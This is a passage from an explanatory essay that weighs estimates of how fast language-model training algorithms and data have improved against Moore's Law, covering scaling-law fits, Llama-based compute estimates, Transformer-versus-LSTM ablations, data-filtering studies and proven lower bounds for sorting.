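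*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this method to recent language models. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are hard to use over long periods because the best models often come close to full marks within a year or two. The paper therefore combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 (2025) scores 2.65. Few models have exactly the same capability, so the paper groups them into bands 0.3 units wide, ten of which had enough record-setting models to fit a trend line. In those bands, the compute needed fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

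The spread is this wide because each line has few points. Each band contained 6 to 12 models, and a line could be drawn through as few as three that set records. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. Scher (2025) used the same method and found a median of 16-fold a year, then settled on a guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold, according to Epoch AI.

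### Adding time to a scaling law

The second method uses all the models at once, including those that set no record. Erdil and Besiroglu developed it in 2022 for image recognition, where they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. Ho and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024.

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models they had all the data they needed: the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on a standard text. The texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. The models came out between 2012 and 2023. Some papers described many similar models, so they kept at most three from each paper, which removed about 50 more models.

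They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which has one term for model size and one for data, and let both terms shrink over time:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce each term. The constants A and B differ between the texts, because some texts are harder to predict, but the exponents and the rates are the same for all. The formula omits the irreducible loss, E, because the data were too noisy to determine it and including it made little difference to the estimated rate.

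The halving time follows from comparing progress with extra resources. After t years, progress has multiplied the data term by e^(−ht). Multiplying the training data by e^(ht/β) would have reduced the term by the same amount, so t years of progress are worth that much extra data. The factor reaches 2 after

T_D = (β / h) × ln 2

years. By the same reasoning, progress is worth a doubling of the parameters after T_N = (α / g) × ln 2 years. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two savings multiply and their halving times combine in the usual way:

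1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one language model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted its loss. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

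Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data. It is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which corresponds to a halving time of 2 to 20 months. The central estimate did not change. Even the slow end is a little faster than a doubling every two years.

Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Doubling every two years would have given a 23-fold increase. They warn against taking the 22,000-fold figure literally, because no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Over the same period, developers increased the compute they used about a million-fold, so most of the improvement in language models came from using more compute. In a separate calculation that averages each factor's contribution to performance, compute accounts for 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

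These figures cover only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. They exclude post-training, in which developers then teach the model to follow instructions and to reason.

### Estimating the effect of compute separately

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. For its main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore works out the effect of compute first. It assumes that

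C = k × ln F + b

where C is the model's capability, F its training compute in FLOP and b the quality of its algorithms and data. Meta released each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, trained in much the same way, so differences within a generation should show the effect of compute alone. Three generations, with four models each, give an average k of 0.168. With this value, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units.

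Calculating b for other models shows that it rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models of their time. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the estimated rate of progress is about 6-fold a year.

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it greatly change the estimated rate. The first two Llama generations give rates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20-fold. The paper questions the last figure because nothing known about Llama 3.1 explains it. Across the three generations, the 95% intervals range from 1-fold to 50-fold. They include the uncertainty in how fast b rose but not the uncertainty in each k, which was estimated from four models.

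Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also fitted a statistical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Epoch AI gives their result as 3-fold a year and classes it as mostly pre-training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the same result as 3.5-fold a year in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and describe it as covering the whole training process.

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, called the evidence on algorithmic progress "pretty shoddy". His best guess was that algorithms improve 10-fold a year across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess is his judgement of the other estimates, so it isn't a separate measurement.

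| Estimate | Data and period | Factor per year | Interval | Halving or doubling time | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law | Transistors per chip | 1.41 | – | 24 months | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition, up to 2022 | 2.5 | – | 9 months | Training of image networks |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%), later 1.5 to 64 | 8.4 months | Pre-training |
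| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 (95%, three model families) | 4.6 months | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, 2025 | Language models, up to 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) | 2.8 months | Mostly pre-training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models, up to 2025 | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%) | 7 to 8 months | Mostly pre-training |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | 3.6 months | All training |

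### What could bias the estimates

The data are thin even for the older models. When Ho and colleagues left out all Transformers, about half of their models, their central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, where a negative value would mean that algorithms were getting worse. They also note that the models differ in how they split text into tokens and in other details of testing, and that researchers may have moved towards more flattering tests over time. They think the fall in loss is too large for this to explain.

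For newer models, the main gap in the data is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the compute figures for models released since 2024 as uncertain. If outsiders misjudge every model's compute by the same factor, their estimate of the rate of progress is unaffected, because it depends only on the change over time. But if their figures are right for 2023 and only half the true value for 2025, the growing error will make them overstate progress by a factor of √2 a year, the same rate as Moore's Law.

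Another source of error is that models trained with more compute also tend to use better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeats its calculation with k estimated from all models instead of from the Llama generations. Newer models owe part of their capability to better methods, so compute appears more powerful than it is and k rises to 0.22. The estimated rate drops to 2.7-fold a year for the most capable models, or 3.5-fold for the most efficient ones. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time in a single step gives 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. These rates all come from one collection of models, and the highest is about seven times the lowest.

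#### Differences between developers

The fitted formulas also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. This is clearly false, and it can distort estimates of how much compute helps. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Two companies release models in the same year, and the one with ten times as much compute also has slightly better methods, worth 2 points, so its model scores 12 points higher. A researcher who assumes equal methods will attribute all 12 points to the extra compute.

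A year later the larger company uses ten times more compute again and gains 20 points. In reality, 10 of these come from compute and 10 from better methods, so the methods have become ten times more efficient. The researcher attributes 12 points to compute and 8 to methods, and calculates a gain of 10^(8/12), or 4.6-fold. If the larger company had started with methods 2 points worse than its rival's, the researcher would have attributed 8 points to compute and 12 to methods, and calculated a gain of 10^(12/8), or 32-fold. The estimate can be too low or too high, depending on whether the companies with the most compute also have the best methods.

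Parker Whitfill made this objection to an earlier estimate by Anson Ho. According to Ho's review for Epoch AI, Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho called the rebuttal potentially "quite a devastating" one. If the 8.4-month halving time were also off by a factor of nine, the compute needed would halve only about every six years, three times slower than Moore's Law.

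#### Distillation, targeted training and post-training

Distillation can make progress look faster, because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model and leave out the large model that supplied its training material. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. This usually counts as about a 33-fold gain, although nobody could have made DistilBERT without first training BERT. The effect on the overall estimates seems small. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves out known distilled models, and including them changes its estimate from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some of the remaining models may be distilled too.

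Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. To test for this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about as much as the leading models improve in a fifth of a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result is not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect, and a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

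Estimates of algorithmic progress will be too low if they leave out the benefits of post-training, and too high if they count those benefits but leave out the compute spent on them. Davidson and colleagues found that a single post-training technique usually improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that, on science and mathematics tests, the first models trained to reason before answering made a gain equivalent to about 10 times more training compute. These are one-off gains, and there is too little public information about post-training compute to turn them into a yearly rate. The AI company Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3-fold a year, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it.

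Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but the proportion the Transformer saves depends on the size of the run.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

Measuring progress against a fixed, public target avoids several of these problems. OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early large language model, in 2019, and people have been finding more efficient ways to match it ever since. Cunningham and colleagues state that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a 2.5-fold reduction each year, or a halving every 8.9 months, which is very close to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

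The 700-fold figure appears in a footnote with no source or hardware details. Training time also falls with faster chips or more of them, so comparing 2019 machines with 2026 machines would capture hardware gains as well as better algorithms. Two public records give similar or related results, and they treat hardware differently.

The first is a record of cost. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000. In January 2026 he trained a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, in about three hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. This resembles the 700-fold claim, but it is measured in dollars, so it includes cheaper computation. Karpathy also used a different target, a combined score on 22 tests instead of the loss.

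If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, in line with the long-run trend for AI chips, hardware accounts for roughly a 7-fold gain over seven years. The remaining gain is about 85-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which means a halving every 13 months. Part of that remainder may come from keeping the chips busier.

The second record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Every entry runs on eight H100 chips, so faster hardware plays no part. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the best time for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. This 31-fold improvement means the time halved every 4.4 months on average.

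Programmers can also save time by using the same chips more efficiently, without reducing the number of operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines how much of the improvement came from such savings, using AI models' estimates of the FLOP used for each record. FLOP fell about as fast as training time, so most of the gain appears to come from needing less computation. The two rates differed more in a similar contest with a medium-sized GPT-2. The small-model contest probably still overstates general progress, because participants tune every detail for one model and one loss target, and some of their improvements may be useless elsewhere.

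The 700-fold figure may come from a study of this contest that Cunningham also led for METR (2026), but the footnote doesn't cite it. Without a source, it is unclear whether the figure includes faster hardware. Even if it does, hardware would have to account for a factor of more than 60 before the algorithmic part fell to the rate of Moore's Law, since a doubling every two years gives 11-fold over seven years.

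### How secure is "faster than Moore's Law"?

Every central estimate in the table is well above 1.41-fold a year, and most of the intervals are too. Anson Ho argues in his review for Epoch AI that such agreement between different methods is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent. Several of them share authors, and they rely on similar information about the same well-known models, so they could share the same errors.

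The claim is wrong only if the 8.4-month halving time is too short by a factor of almost three. If Whitfill's objection is right, the fitted estimates could be off by that much. But the objection can't explain the GPT-2 speedrun, which involves no guesses about compute or differences between companies. Training time on the same machine fell by 97% between May 2024 and March 2026. If the compute needed had halved only every six years, training time would have fallen by about a fifth, unless programmers had found large savings of other kinds.

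The speedrun involves only small models, and the evidence for larger ones is less direct. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, and Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from the difference. The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who ran experiments on individual innovations. Cunningham and colleagues summarise this result as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which is barely faster than Moore's Law, and 2.5-fold for the largest.

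In other fields, algorithms sometimes improve faster than hardware, but often don't. Ho and colleagues cite Sherry and Thompson (2021), who studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that 30% to 43% improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size. Software for linear programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, became 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, while hardware became 20 times faster.

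On this evidence, the compute needed to match an existing AI capability has very probably halved more often than once every two years, so algorithms have improved faster than Moore's Law. They have also very probably improved faster than actual computation per dollar, which has grown by between 32% and 49% a year. The size of the lead is far less certain. The evidence fits both 2-fold and 10-fold improvement a year, which differ by a factor of about 3,000 over five years.

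## Where the measured algorithmic gains come from

In 1975 Moore estimated how much bigger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts had each contributed to the growth in chip components. Gundlach and colleagues attempted a similar breakdown for language models, starting from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a steady supply of new ideas produced that gain, testing the best-known ideas one by one should recover a good part of it. In small training runs, the ideas they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten combined.

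### Testing innovations one at a time

An ablation experiment replaces one component of a system with an older version and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran these experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla. They recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

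| Change | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each main step instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | Supplies the non-linear step in each layer | 1.17 |
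| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler way of normalising | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of the training steps over time | under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap, so multiplying them can overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four of its components returned to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would overstate how much the modern engine contributes. The size of the overlap depends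 on the method. When they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the gain over the Retro Transformer was 2.7-fold, much closer to the prediction.

Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other work: about 2-fold for mixture of experts, up to 3-fold for better data and about 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

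One objection is that the study tested too few ideas. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment from 2026, counts more than 40 innovations in the field and credits one of them, the Muon optimiser, with a twofold gain. A co-author replied that the study stops in 2023 and that Muon and several others came later. Filling the gap with small innovations would also take many of them. A factor of 290 would require about 31 innovations worth 20% each, even if their gains multiplied in full.

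### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters and the Transformers up to 29 million, with at most 40 tokens of web text per parameter. By the 6 × N × D rule, the largest Transformer took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a little less than AlexNet. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted one curve to each design:

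Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

When compute and the loss above 1.9 are both plotted on logarithmic scales, each curve becomes a straight line with the exponent as its slope. If two designs had the same exponent, their lines would be parallel, and the horizontal distance between them, the compute-equivalent gain, would be the same at every scale. The Transformer's line is steeper, so the gain grows as compute increases.

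Take a Transformer trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its loss is 86.2 / (10¹⁶)^0.093 = 2.80 above the minimum. An LSTM reaches the same loss when 39.7 / C^0.067 = 2.80, which gives

C = (39.7 / 2.80)^(1/0.067) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The LSTM needs 15 times as much compute. Repeating the calculation for larger Transformers gives the following figures.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the minimum | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
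|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.80 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.83 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |

Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, even though neither design changes. Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. Changing each exponent by 0.0005, which is within rounding, can more than double the gain in the last row or cut it by more than half. By contrast, the Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes to the Transformer since 2017 barely altered the slope.

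The other scale-dependent change is a corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for bigger models and relatively little for more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both about equally, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget that Gundlach and colleagues assume for 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The corrected split saves a factor of 3.7 in compute at this budget and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. The two rules perform almost equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team studied, so the error wasted substantial compute only as models grew. The calculation assumes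 that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unknown for many models.

Extrapolated to the 2023 budget, the gains are

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain and Chinchilla scaling for 16%, together 88%. Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture of experts, for which other studies estimate a twofold gain. The total gain of 3,360-fold over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, or a doubling every 11 months. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total is 6.5 times as large, and better data, better tokenizers or a slightly different exponent could explain the difference.

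### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times the largest run in the experiments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho described an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He added that the dependence on scale could change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the difference between the two slopes. With the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, making that difference 25% smaller cuts the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold, a doubling time of 15 months. Making it 25% larger raises the gain to 35,860-fold, a doubling time of 9 months. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so the breakdown is more reliable than the total. The figures also changed between revisions. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory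 behind the study, summarised an earlier version that extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and attributed 91% of the gain to the two changes.

Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, an older optimiser, was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that removed most of the difference. The experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers also used passages of only 128 tokens, far shorter than the texts that current models handle.

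The study may also understate the role of scale. It treats the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute, to 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Their estimates differ widely, but if either is right, even less of the measured progress came from innovations that help equally at every scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago group had already concluded that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

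### Why the yearly rate depends on the reference model

Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, the same series of models can show fast progress or none, depending on the reference model. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute C as C^0.39, so it increases by a factor of 4.1^0.39 = 1.73 each year without any new invention. This effect explains the 63% yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for their mixture-of-experts series against LSTMs. The growth falls to zero when the reference is an ordinary Transformer.

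Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A developer who trains with 10²² FLOP saves far more by avoiding LSTMs than one who trains with 10¹⁶. But this saving grows only because compute budgets grow. The fitted formulas behind most estimates of the yearly rate assume that efficiency improves with time, so they count this effect as algorithmic progress.

Forethought estimates how much difference compute growth makes, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

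The source of these gains weakens the analogy with Moore's Law. Much of the measured algorithmic gain came from the transformer, a design published in 2017, and only developers who could afford ever larger training runs got the full benefit. With Moore's Law, chipmakers had to develop a new manufacturing process for each generation, and anyone who bought the chips benefited.

### Slower than Moore's Law in small runs

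Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 could be only about 20-fold at about 10¹⁶ FLOP. They compare this with the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law gives in ten years, but their period is closer to eleven years, over which doubling every two years gives a 45-fold gain. A 20-fold gain over eleven years is a doubling every 31 months.

This estimate doesn't need the long extrapolation, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is within the range of their experiments. But it leaves out data and tokenizers, and most estimates of algorithmic progress include better data. With both included, the rough total of 76-fold would mean a doubling every 21 months, slightly faster than Moore's Law. That total uses the highest plausible gain for data and assumes that gains multiply, which the ablations suggest they don't.

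In small runs the two trends are close, and which one is ahead depends on whether improvements in data count as algorithmic progress. But AlexNet used 27 times as much compute as a 10¹⁶ FLOP run in 2012, and no developer would train a useful language model with so little today. The estimate is therefore a reason not to apply one rate at every scale, and it is weak evidence about the compute needed to train the models people use.

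### The case that most progress is data progress

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argued that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because "algorithmic progress" has become a name for whatever compute doesn't explain. His main example compares Qwen3, from 2025, with Llama 2, from 2023. He calls their designs and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to its training data.

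Developers once trained models mostly on unselected web pages, but they now add large amounts of material aimed at the skills they want, including AI-written mathematics and code, answers from paid experts and simulated websites in which models practise tasks. Beren compares this to coaching a child for one exam. The coached child does much better than an equally gifted uncoached child, and the exam doesn't cover whatever else the other child knows. As a sign of how much developers spend on training data, he cites two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion.

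Beren admits that he offers no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is not a clean test because, as he says, Qwen3's dataset is bigger as well as better, and training on more tokens takes more compute. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible because tenfold progress a year would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency over the six years between GPT-2 and the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3, and their designs look too similar to explain that. But Epoch AI also notes that some studies still find very fast progress after leaving out known distilled models.

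Beren proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the newer designs or the newer data help more.

### Swapping models and datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a larger grid. The experimenters chose one public model recipe (the model's design, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a set of useful pages that a trained classifier picked from a far larger scrape of the web.

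They trained combinations of the two with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer in every run. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and training data. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a model's own training data would not be comparable between datasets.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7.

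| Source of the gain, 2019–2025 | Total | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Better model recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 38 months |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| Moore's Law | 8 | 1.41 | 24 months |

Data and recipes together improved somewhat faster than Moore's Law. Recipes alone improved much more slowly, and also more slowly than computation per dollar, which has grown by about 32% a year over the long run.

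The joint gain is also well below the 44-fold product of 12.0 and 3.7. The experimenters describe the two gains as mostly independent because a model that adds a fixed bonus for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains overlap heavily in compute saved, the measure that matters here, much as the components did in the ablations.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, offered an earlier guess at why matching GPT-2 had become 600 times cheaper in seven years: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. The factor of 5 for learning algorithms works out to 1.26-fold a year, almost the same as the 1.24 in the experiment. The writer had no experience of training language models and chose the numbers to fit the total, so the agreement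 is encouraging but does not independently confirm the result.

### What the data experiment leaves out

The benchmark probably increases the measured gain from data. The experiment scored models on general-knowledge questions in English, which favour models trained on carefully selected web pages. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, scored much lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, although the experimenters expect the Pile to give better results in larger runs. On a programming test, the Pile might have given better results even in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues and Ho and colleagues instead measure loss on a fixed text, where better training data may make little difference, so their results and the 12-fold gain from data can both be right.

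A typical gain from data is hard to estimate for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison, at compute budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

Tuning also affects these results, and the experimenters adjusted mainly the learning rate. They expect the true uncertainty for the recipes to be larger than their error bars. One newer recipe, GPT-NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, possibly because the benchmark scores were noisy. The experiments did not cover post-training. They also left out data written by AI models or paid experts, which is central to Beren's argument.

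The largest uncertainty is again scale, but here it works in the opposite direction. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) examined training on captioned images from the web. Keeping only the best-rated 10% helped when compute was scarce, but it helped less as compute grew and eventually hurt. With more compute, a model trains on the same few good examples more times and learns less from each repetition.

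*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found the same for language models. It compared a random 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the filtered versions stayed ahead of the unfiltered text however long the model trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually beat all five. Large models even benefited from added pages whose words were in random order, apparently because related words still appeared on the same page.

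Developers still have reason to filter their data for now. Mohri and colleagues predict that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens will beat a standard filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about ten thousand times Forethought's figure for the largest current runs. But the advantage of strict filtering should shrink well before that point, so the 12.0-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP probably overstates the importance of filtering for the largest models.

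### Are there any new ideas?

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* goes further, linking each of four breakthroughs to a source of data that researchers had not used on a large scale before. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, Transformers from the text of the web, chatbots from people's ratings of answers, and reasoning models from programs that check whether an answer is right. It argues that the underlying methods existed by the 1990s, and that without the Transformer, researchers might have achieved much the same results by training LSTMs on web text. As evidence, it describes a team that spent about a year developing a different design, which performed about as well as a Transformer on the same data.

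The scaling experiments count against the strong form of this claim. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same text, and the Transformers needed far less compute, an advantage that grew with scale. Even at the lower end of their sensitivity test, a model like Chinchilla would have needed hundreds of times more compute if it had been built with LSTMs. Equal performance between two good modern designs doesn't show that an older design would have matched them. The weaker claim, that each breakthrough depended on new data as well as a suitable method, fits the evidence much better.

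Counting FLOP also misses much of what model research has achieved. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's attention step, saves time and memory without reducing the FLOP count. Other changes keep large training runs stable or let a model handle much longer texts. These innovations appear to help little or not at all in small experiments, because small runs rarely have the problems they solve. Without them, developers could not have trained models at the larger scales where the Transformer gains most.

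## What could set a limit to algorithmic efficiency

Moore could tell in 1975 that chip designs had little waste left to remove, but AI researchers have no similar way to see how much waste remains in their training methods. For some older problems in computer science, however, mathematicians have proved the minimum amount of work any method must do.

### Sorting a million names

Suppose a computer has to put n names in alphabetical order and can only compare two names at a time. A naive method compares almost every name with every other, which takes about 0.5(n² + n) comparisons, or 5 × 10¹¹ for a million names. Merge sort starts with single names and merges them into sorted lists of two, then four, then eight, and so on. Each round takes at most n comparisons. A million names need 20 rounds, so merge sort takes about 2 × 10⁷ comparisons in total, 25,000 times fewer than the naive method.

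No method based on comparisons can do much better. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and the computer has to find out which one it has. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Sorting every possible list therefore requires

k ≥ log₂(n!)

Three names can be in six orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting three names by comparing pairs requires at least three comparisons in the worst case. For a million names, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 18,488,885 comparisons. Merge sort is within 10% of that.

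The proof covers only methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, counting sort can count how often each number occurs and then write the numbers out in order. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives its running time as 4n steps, which is 4 million for a million items. A proven minimum applies to one exactly stated problem and one set of permitted operations, and changing either can allow a better method.

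The minimum is much less clear for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the main operation in AI training. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and n columns. Any method has to read all the entries, so the work must grow at least as fast as n². When n is 10,000, n³ is 10,000 times as large as n². Mathematicians have found methods that come closer to n², but Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) calls the gains of recent decades "fairly modest". Sherry and Thompson write that, as far as they know, nobody has used the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd method or its successors in practice, because their fixed overheads are enormous.

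### How far classical algorithms have improved

Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. A family contains all the methods that give exact solutions to the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if the number of steps it needed in the worst case grew more slowly with problem size, for example as n log n instead of n². They compared each family's yearly improvement with the growth in processor speed between 1978 and 2017.

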